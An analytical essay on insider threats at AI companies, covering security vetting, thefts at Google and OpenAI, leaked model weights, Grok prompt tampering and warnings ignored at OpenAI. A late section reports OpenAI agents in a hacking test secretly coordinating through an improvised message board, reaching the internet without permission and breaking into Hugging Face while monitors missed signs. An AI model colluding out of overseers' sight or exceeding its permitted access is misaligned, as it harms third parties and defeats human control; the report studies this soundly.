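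Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and apparently none of his fellow union members reported his militant remarks. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Employees had a duty to report suspicious behaviour, but the rule gave them little reason to report a colleague.

Missed warnings seem to be common. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues before the attack, a much higher share than in the Defense Department study that RAND cites. The sabotage study covered only known attackers, so it does not show how many harmless employees also caused concern. In the same study, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a demotion, dispute or dismissal. Bunn and Sagan recommend measures against bullying bosses and complaint procedures that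 lead to action, which might prevent some harm without extra monitoring.

False alarms can also train people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several detectors, but guards had stopped responding promptly to alarms. A new system had been raising ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months.

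Tests can mislead if the people being tested have too much influence over them. Years earlier, the contractor that guarded Y-12 had told its guards up to three weeks in advance where mock attackers would strike. The guards received top marks, and the exercises helped earn $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI developer that hires a team to imitate a malicious insider should keep the details from the security staff and managers whose work it is testing.

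### Senior people under suspicion

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, the branch that looks for spies. He could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's controls need especially close monitoring. At an AI company, these people would include the security chief.

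An even more senior official, Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) director John Deutch, kept highly classified files on home computers that he had also used to connect to the internet. CIA staff found the files when he left office in December 1996, and the agency's inspector general later found that senior officials had not investigated promptly or thoroughly. The CIA did not suspend Deutch's clearances until August 1999, two years and eight months after he left office, whereas a nuclear worker could face such a precaution the same day. President Bill Clinton pardoned Deutch in January 2001.

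Political leaders can also override the clearance process. Presidents do not need a clearance and can grant one to someone else against security officials' advice. In 2019 Tricia Newbold, who worked in the White House security office, told a congressional committee that her superiors had overturned decisions to deny clearances to 25 people. Her superiors may have had the legal power to do so, but the security concerns could still have been valid.

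Government has investigators outside the ordinary chain of command. Many inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. But their independence has limits. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law, but the eight who had sued did not get their jobs back.

### Screening AI workers in the United States

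US government employees and contractors who work with AI on classified networks need clearances, like other staff there. A private company that handles classified information must also run an insider-threat programme, and its senior management official, often the chief executive, must normally hold a clearance. This is one of the few ways executives already face outside screening, but it does not cover work on a commercial model's weights. The senior management official also appoints the person who runs the insider-threat programme.

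A company cannot simply request clearances for the rest of its staff, because the government grants them only to people who need classified information for official work, and almost always only to citizens. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities, although their experts did not list this among the ten most important priorities.

In June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Agencies can help these companies vet staff, share threat intelligence with them and test security jointly. This help could give companies information that a commercial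 background check would miss. Because participation is voluntary, the companies that most need the help could decline it.

A week later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts these events. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

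In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that risk-based vetting would protect national security while letting US companies keep recruiting abroad. Their approach is more precise than a ban, which would also remove many trustworthy researchers. However, vetting may be slower and less reliable when researchers' records are in countries that will not cooperate with US investigators.

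Companies are also hiring people with government experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit insiders, but they no longer have their old agencies' legal powers.

### China's travel limits

By May 2026 the Chinese government had told some startup founders, researchers and executives working on AI at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state firms. Officials choose which AI workers to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by their rank or employer.

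The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the government extended the requirement in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits cover. Separate public rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to bar people deemed a threat to industrial or technological security from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

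Unlike most company controls, these limits apply to executives as well as their staff. They may make it harder for a foreign company or intelligence service to recruit someone in person, but they do not stop anyone from sending files or misusing a model at home. The limits could also lead ambitious engineers to leave China before they become important enough to restrict. No published evidence shows whether the limits have prevented a leak.

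### What AI companies could copy

Some government methods depend on powers that companies lack, while others mainly require clear rules and the will to apply them.

| Government practice | What it depends on | How well it could work at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Access to police and intelligence records | Poorly without government help |
| Temporary suspension of access | A rule that lets security staff act before they have proof | Well, if the rule includes executives |
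| Two-person rule | Two people who both understand the task | Well for copying weights, but too slow for most research |
| Monitoring of classified networks | Separate systems with limited uses | Well for isolated systems that hold weights, less well for ordinary research |
| Independent inspector general | Access to evidence and a route around management | Only if the board or a law creates a similar office |

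Criminal law deters government insiders more directly than it deters AI company employees. A person can go to prison for giving classified documents to someone who isn't authorised to have them. Prosecutors can use trade-secret law against an AI employee who steals model weights, with a maximum sentence of 15 years if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. But the company first has to notice the theft and persuade the authorities to act.

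Cultural differences may be harder to overcome. People who join an intelligence agency expect to limit what they discuss and to answer questions about their private lives. AI researchers often expect to share ideas widely and may have offers from less restrictive employers. A company could reserve the most intrusive screening for the few people who can copy model weights or change the monitoring.

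Closer government involvement also gives employees a new superior who could abuse the clearance system. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. He also ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If AI researchers needed government approval to do their jobs, a president could use the same power against a developer whose staff had criticised the administration. An independent appeal, with written reasons and a deadline for the decision, would give those researchers some protection.

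## Cases of staff who took or tried to take AI secrets

For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of an official inquiry is a criminal trial or a lawsuit, in which the company has to show what its monitoring recorded and when somebody looked at the records. Only a few such cases are public, partly because companies can miss a theft or choose to dismiss the employee quietly rather than expose their weaknesses at a trial. The known cases therefore show how thefts were detected, but not how often detection fails. Two known thefts could mean four in total if companies detected half of them, or 40 if they detected one in 20.

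### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that lets thousands of chips in a data centre work as one supercomputer for training and running AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. The documents explained how to build the infrastructure for AI models but did not include any model's weights.

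The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's controls at the time. Software logged certain data transfers into and out of the network. Google also combined badge records, logins and network addresses in one database, which software and analysts searched for signs of malicious activity. The US government requires its own agencies to pool records in a similar way. Google's security team received an alert if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. Google automatically restricted the network access of staff who travelled to China, North Korea or Iran.

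On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal account, according to trial evidence reported by The Wire China. He continued uploading until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors said the way he copied the material helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's systems still recorded the uploads, and investigators found the record when they eventually searched his history.

Ding uploaded more than 1,200 documents in total, with over 14,000 pages. Stopping him after the first day would have prevented about nine-tenths of the uploads. A data limit designed to protect model weights might not have helped, because the collection, even with its 4,374 screenshots, was probably less than 1% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

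In June 2022 a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 until March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. His contract with Google forbade outside work that competed with Google's business, but he did not tell Google about either company.

Ding's work laptop held more warning signs from August 2023. According to its records, he uploaded a product video to his personal account, and an executive at MiraclePlus, a Chinese firm that invests in start-ups, opened it three days later. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed Google's technology. They also said Ding downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a call in which a Google vice president was supposed to give him a reference. The vice president had never met him, and prosecutors said Ding had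 set up the email account used to agree to the call.

Google first investigated Ding that December, after its monitoring detected that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about other employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, where Ding was. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he was not looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

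Fuller was investigating a possible resignation, and the answers he received fitted that suspicion, but he could have checked them. A search of Ding's earlier uploads would have revealed the main theft, as one did three weeks later. Google's badge records would also have raised questions, because they showed Ding at the office on the day Fuller thought he was elsewhere. Another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December.

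Closing the case left Ding able to download the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did so less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

On 29 December Google received a tip that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. MiraclePlus had published a biography of him almost five weeks earlier. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history. The search exposed the uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

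Camera footage showed who had scanned the badge, and that employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the employee as one of Ding's former interns. A former intern may have found it awkward to refuse or report a more senior colleague. Ding was only a mid-level engineer, but even a small difference in rank can weaken a control that depends on people speaking up.

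The known loss grew during the investigation. Google knew of 66 files in early December 2023. When prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, they counted more than 500, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The February 2025 indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. A company's first count of what an insider took may therefore be far too low, even if the company is honest.

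Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had made the notes to remember his own work and had never used, sold or shared them. They also argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs required them. Both statements could be true, since prosecutors described only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Even so, the defence's figure suggests that many of the documents Ding collected were open to far more people than needed them.

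On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the uploads he was charged over. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

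The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the maximum was ten years on each count. Ding must also repay more than $189,000. His fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

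### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan has not reached trial, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has been a U.S. permanent resident since 2020.

As an employee, he could enter OpenAI's San Francisco offices and use its internal AI tools. But he was not authorised to use or attend meetings in one executive conference room, according to the criminal complaint, as summarised by the Associated Press in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Company leaders used the room for their own meetings and to brief government officials.

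OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind the room's television on 30 September 2026. The search was a routine check, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. No software alarm prompted it. Network monitoring can easily miss a recorder that stores sound by itself, because it need not connect to the company's computers.

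The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it in September, almost a dozen times according to the Associated Press and eight times according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. On 5 October, the new camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. The same day, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device.

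Waiting for someone to return for the device gave investigators much stronger evidence than the device alone would have. It also meant that the person who had planted it might keep working in the building for several days. A company that waits has to limit what the suspect could do in the meantime, and no one who could be a suspect should decide whether to wait.

Other signs were already in OpenAI's records. From 17 August to 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where outside partners met OpenAI's staff. The first query came 44 days before the sweep. Antena 3 adds that he repeatedly asked the tool about OpenAI's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and about a visit by officials from the Saudi communications ministry.

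Employees look up rooms and meetings every day, so software that flagged every query would overwhelm its users with false alarms. His queries became suspicious when investigators combined them with his presence near a room he had no reason to visit. A human assistant might have wondered why an engineer wanted details of an executive meeting, but an AI tool that can read calendars and messages may simply provide them unless the company limits the information it can give each employee.

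OpenAI said publicly that it had used its own models to understand the device and identify who had planted it. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thought people had probably done the key work, with AI in a supporting role. Pilton had no inside knowledge of the investigation, but the published evidence gives his view some support, because a film of the suspect and a bag containing his wallet would identify him without AI. The models could still have saved time by searching records or analysing the device's software.

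It is unclear how long Alfozan recorded meetings. According to the complaint, he installed the device around 28 September, so the sweep would have found it within two days. But in November, prosecutors told the court that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. They had found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop. Both accounts could be true if he had removed and replaced the device, or had used another one first. The later filing suggests that OpenAI missed the recording for weeks.

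OpenAI announced in October that it had no sign that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the most valuable files, but a microphone could still capture discussions of research plans, business strategy and methods. The case strengthens the argument for regular sweeps for listening devices. Soundproof rooms, on which RAND's experts disagreed, would not have stopped a device inside the room.

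Prosecutors say that many of the recordings may contain trade secrets, and that at least one captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. They also found photographs of a confidential partnership document on Alfozan's phone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), he had sorted the recordings by date, named them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. The published accounts contain no evidence that he gave any of the recordings to anyone else.

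The government's claims about his motive have weakened. In October prosecutors alleged that he had Saudi backing, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026), and the director of national intelligence linked the case to national security. The indictment of 27 October charged him only with intercepting conversations. By mid-November prosecutors had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, though they still stressed his frequent contact with Saudi officials. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

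On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His work may have involved some of that material, so having it does not by itself show that he stole it. He faces up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

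### Engineers who left for a competitor

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned. The company says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of records from software that looks for data leaving its systems. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

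If the complaint is accurate, xAI found the copying in 17 days, compared with 19 months for Google, but by then Li had been gone for two weeks. The software recorded the transfer while he was still an employee, but nobody read the record in time to question him or recover the laptop before he left. A resignation is a good time to check an employee's recent transfers, because resignations are rare enough to justify an investigator's attention.

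An earlier case involved a much more senior employee, Anthony Levandowski, who was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project. He downloaded thousands of files in December 2015, shortly before he left, and then founded a company that Uber bought. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said its concern deepened a year after the downloads, when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing a circuit board that resembled Waymo's own design.

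Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of the sentence. He was prosecuted despite his rank, but like John Deutch at the CIA, he had a route to clemency that few ordinary employees have.

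### Changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can also alter a model's behaviour without taking anything. A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions it receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to disregard sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who controls xAI, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change.

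On 14 May 2025 another unauthorised change to Grok's prompt led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The February incident had already shown that one person could change the prompt alone, so xAI had had about three months to fix the weakness.

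xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change or give their rank. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an ordinary employee evaded the review or a superior overrode it, and these failures need different remedies. The public found both changes because Grok was answering millions of people. If somebody changed the instructions of a model that only the company used, no outside users would be there to notice.

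### Weights that leaked through approved outsiders

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download a copy. Each approved researcher had received a full copy, so Meta's monitoring of its own staff and network was unlikely to prevent the leak. The identity of the person who posted the link never became public. In June two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak before the release.

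In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models made by Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described the copy as a compressed version of an old model. The compression illustrates RAND's warning that a thief may need much less data than the size of the original file suggests.

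The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to its source. Tracing may deter other customers from leaking a model, but it can't reverse a leak that has already happened. Both developers had given outsiders the complete weights. Access through an interface would have kept the weights on the developers' own machines, but it would also have prevented some of the research for which Meta shared LLaMA.

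### How the cases came to light

Google's and OpenAI's records contained warning signs well before anyone recognised them. A person with the time and authority to question what the records showed would probably have helped more than additional data. This pattern may be less common among unknown cases, because prosecutors need records to prove a theft, and one that left no trace would seldom reach court.

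Outsiders also played a large part in uncovering these cases. A tip exposed most of Ding's uploads, and the case moved quickly once Google combined the tip with its internal records. Internet users spotted the changes to Grok and both leaks of weights. Anthropic learned from an outsider in April 2026 that contractors were misusing its models. Companies therefore need a way to receive warnings from outsiders, and whoever reads those warnings needs access to internal records.

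None of these cases involves a serving executive of a frontier developer caught by the company's own controls, but that is little reassurance if those controls are never applied to executives. The delay shown in the table is the time between the act and its discovery.

| Case | Access | First warning sign | Who or what noticed | Delay | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Confidential documents on chips and data centres | Upload of 129 files in May 2022 | Monitoring caught a later upload; a tip exposed the rest | 19 months | More than 1,200 documents | Just under a year in prison; appeal pending |
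| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Offices and internal AI tools, but no authority to use the room | Queries about meetings from August 2026 | A routine security check | Two days in the complaint; weeks in later filings | Dozens of recorded meetings; no sign of lost weights | On bail; trial due in January 2027 |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Confidential material on Grok | File transfer in July 2025 | A review of security records | 17 days | Confidential files | Temporary ban on generative AI work at OpenAI |
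| Levandowski, Google | Senior role in the self-driving project | Downloads in December 2015 | A supplier's misdirected email raised concern | About a year | Thousands of files; guilty plea on one count | 18-month sentence, then a pardon |
| Grok's instructions, xAI (May 2025) | Ability to change the system prompt | Strange answers | Members of the public | Hours | Nothing taken; altered answers | Change reversed; person not named |
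| LLaMA, Meta | Copies for approved researchers | Link on a public message board | Internet users | A week after the models' announcement | Full weights | Leaker never publicly identified |
| "Miqu", Mistral | Copy held by an early customer | Answers resembling Mistral's | Internet users | Days after the posting | Compressed weights of an old model | Mistral blamed a customer's employee |

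## Cases of staff who warned their superiors

In the theft cases, the warning signs were often in records that nobody had read. When an employee warns a superior, somebody has already noticed the danger, and what happens next depends on who receives the warning and whether that person can act. OpenAI has the fullest public record of such warnings, largely because so many of its current and former staff have talked to journalists, so the record does not show that it ignores more warnings than its competitors.

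### The 2023 intrusion and the China memo

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

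The first reason explains why the executives did not notify customers, but has little to do with whether OpenAI's secrets were safe. The second was a belief, which the FBI could have tested better than OpenAI. They may have been right that the loss was small. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else got hold of her company's latest technology.

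Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI. In 2023 he wrote a memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. NDTV reports that he shared it with some board members after the intrusion, so the warning reached people above the chief executive.

The public does not know what those directors did with it. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that OpenAI's personnel department had given him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board. In April 2024 the company dismissed him, and the two sides disagree about why:

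- OpenAI said he had leaked information, and that the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".
- The Information reported that the alleged leak was to journalists, according to Fortune (2024).
- Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that the dismissal was politically motivated.

Both sides could be partly right. A company may have a valid rule against sharing documents and still enforce it more strictly against a critic. To find out whether OpenAI did this, an investigator would need to know how it treated other employees who had shared similar material.

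Later events support part of the memo. The Hacktron researchers' break-in in July 2026 and Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged recordings suggest that a determined person could obtain the company's secrets, but neither is evidence that China did.

### The complaints about Sam Altman

Before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a board member, sent a 52-page memo to the three directors who did not work for OpenAI. He accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever described these warnings under oath in October 2025, during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

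Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting form because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many staff stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk, so the letter was not purely a judgement on Altman's honesty. Altman returned within days, and two of the three outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

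OpenAI replied in March 2024 by summarising a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which it has not published in full. The review found that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about the safety or security of the company's products. In May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the review.

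This is a rare case in which complaints about the most senior executive, Altman, reached directors who could dismiss him, and the directors did so. Secrecy kept him from interfering, but it also kept the directors from checking the complaints thoroughly. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati's account for some claims and had not checked them with the people involved. An outside investigation before the vote would have given the directors findings to show the staff, although the investigator's questions might have alerted Altman.

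### The exit agreements

OpenAI also discouraged people from speaking after they had left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, expected to lose shares that he said made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

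Altman responded that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, but he was responsible for what he signed. The threat could also silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out.

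Within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The only exception was for agreements in which the promise was mutual. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets.

That June, nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. According to NZ Herald, they claimed that it was putting profits and growth first and had used hardball tactics against staff who wanted to voice concerns. Thirteen people, including one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, signed an accompanying open letter that asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate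 was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

The letter described few specific incidents, so the title of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was a fair question. Former employees could now call the company reckless, but their remaining duty of confidentiality might still prevent them from revealing the evidence, which partly explains the lack of detail.

### A launch date and a week of tests

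Some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure in spring 2024 to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, so that the model GPT-4o could launch in May. Sun Journal attributes this to three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They also said that OpenAI had invited staff to a party celebrating the model before the tests had begun.

The safety tests for GPT-4 Omni took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A representative of the team that ran the tests conceded that the time was compressed but said the team had completed them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

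Nobody has linked GPT-4o to a catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to detect. This doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe would pass even a poor test. But it doesn't support the critics either, and the case would be much better known if a catastrophe had followed.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same month. He said he had disagreed for some time with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that it had put new products ahead of safety. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

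### What OpenAI knew before its models broke into Hugging Face

Staff had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Later press reports suggested that the company had also received a warning that its training methods could lead to such an incident. An unnamed insider said related incidents had been happening for a while.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the most detail about who saw what. The models were working as AI agents on a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they had turned an internal software service into a message board to share discoveries.

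| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders of the July response in a form that made its importance clear |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
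| 5 July | An outage that the agents had caused in the software service | Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day traced the intrusion to its own agents |

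By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have stopped the attack if they had understood either of the first two observations and halted the tests.

Different groups of OpenAI employees each held part of the evidence, as members of Jack Teixeira's unit had, although nobody suggests that OpenAI's staff withheld theirs deliberately. The published account does not describe a manager who understood the danger and dismissed it. The people who handled the 5 July incident treated it as a security problem in one service and did not understand that agents were cooperating against instructions, which another team had already observed. The Information reports that the episode shocked people at the company, so the earlier signs were probably not widely known.

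Management is still responsible for what the company monitored. OpenAI already had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's admission is unusually direct. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and changed this to "should have" in the accompanying blog post. The admission is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because a company has little reason to invent such a failure.

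OpenAI asked two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The groups received about 1,300 records of the agents' work and interviewed staff, and their 91-page analysis explains a great deal about the agents' behaviour. But every decision to carry on despite a warning sign came before that week, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of who knew about the danger and what they decided.

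OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had to justify continuing rather than stopping. This is an improvement, but the 30-minute rule covers alerts from software, and a worried employee may not be able to trigger one.

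### Years of complaints about security

The security complaints at OpenAI that Reuters described in November 2026 began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff complained about research documents on Slack and GitHub as well as the shared code store, and thought a determined intruder could find important information in those documents. NDTV, which carried the report, adds that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

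That last complaint is less closely connected to the Hugging Face incident than it seems. OpenAI says it had tested the environment the models escaped from, and that they got out through previously unknown flaws. A regular review might have missed those flaws too. The sources also spoke to Reuters after the escape, when any earlier worry about testing environments would have seemed more important.

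Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. This would explain why a warning could reach the right person and still not be acted on. An executive can see immediately that a fix would delay the next model by a month, while the theft it might prevent may never happen.

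OpenAI answered that it is one of the world's most heavily targeted organisations and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. Some of its changes closely match the complaints, such as tighter access to sensitive research, regular reviews of internal tools and the August transfer of engineers to security work. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced more security improvements. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement, which included a partnership with the security firm Cathedral Systems and rewards of up to $172,000 for people who find serious weaknesses.

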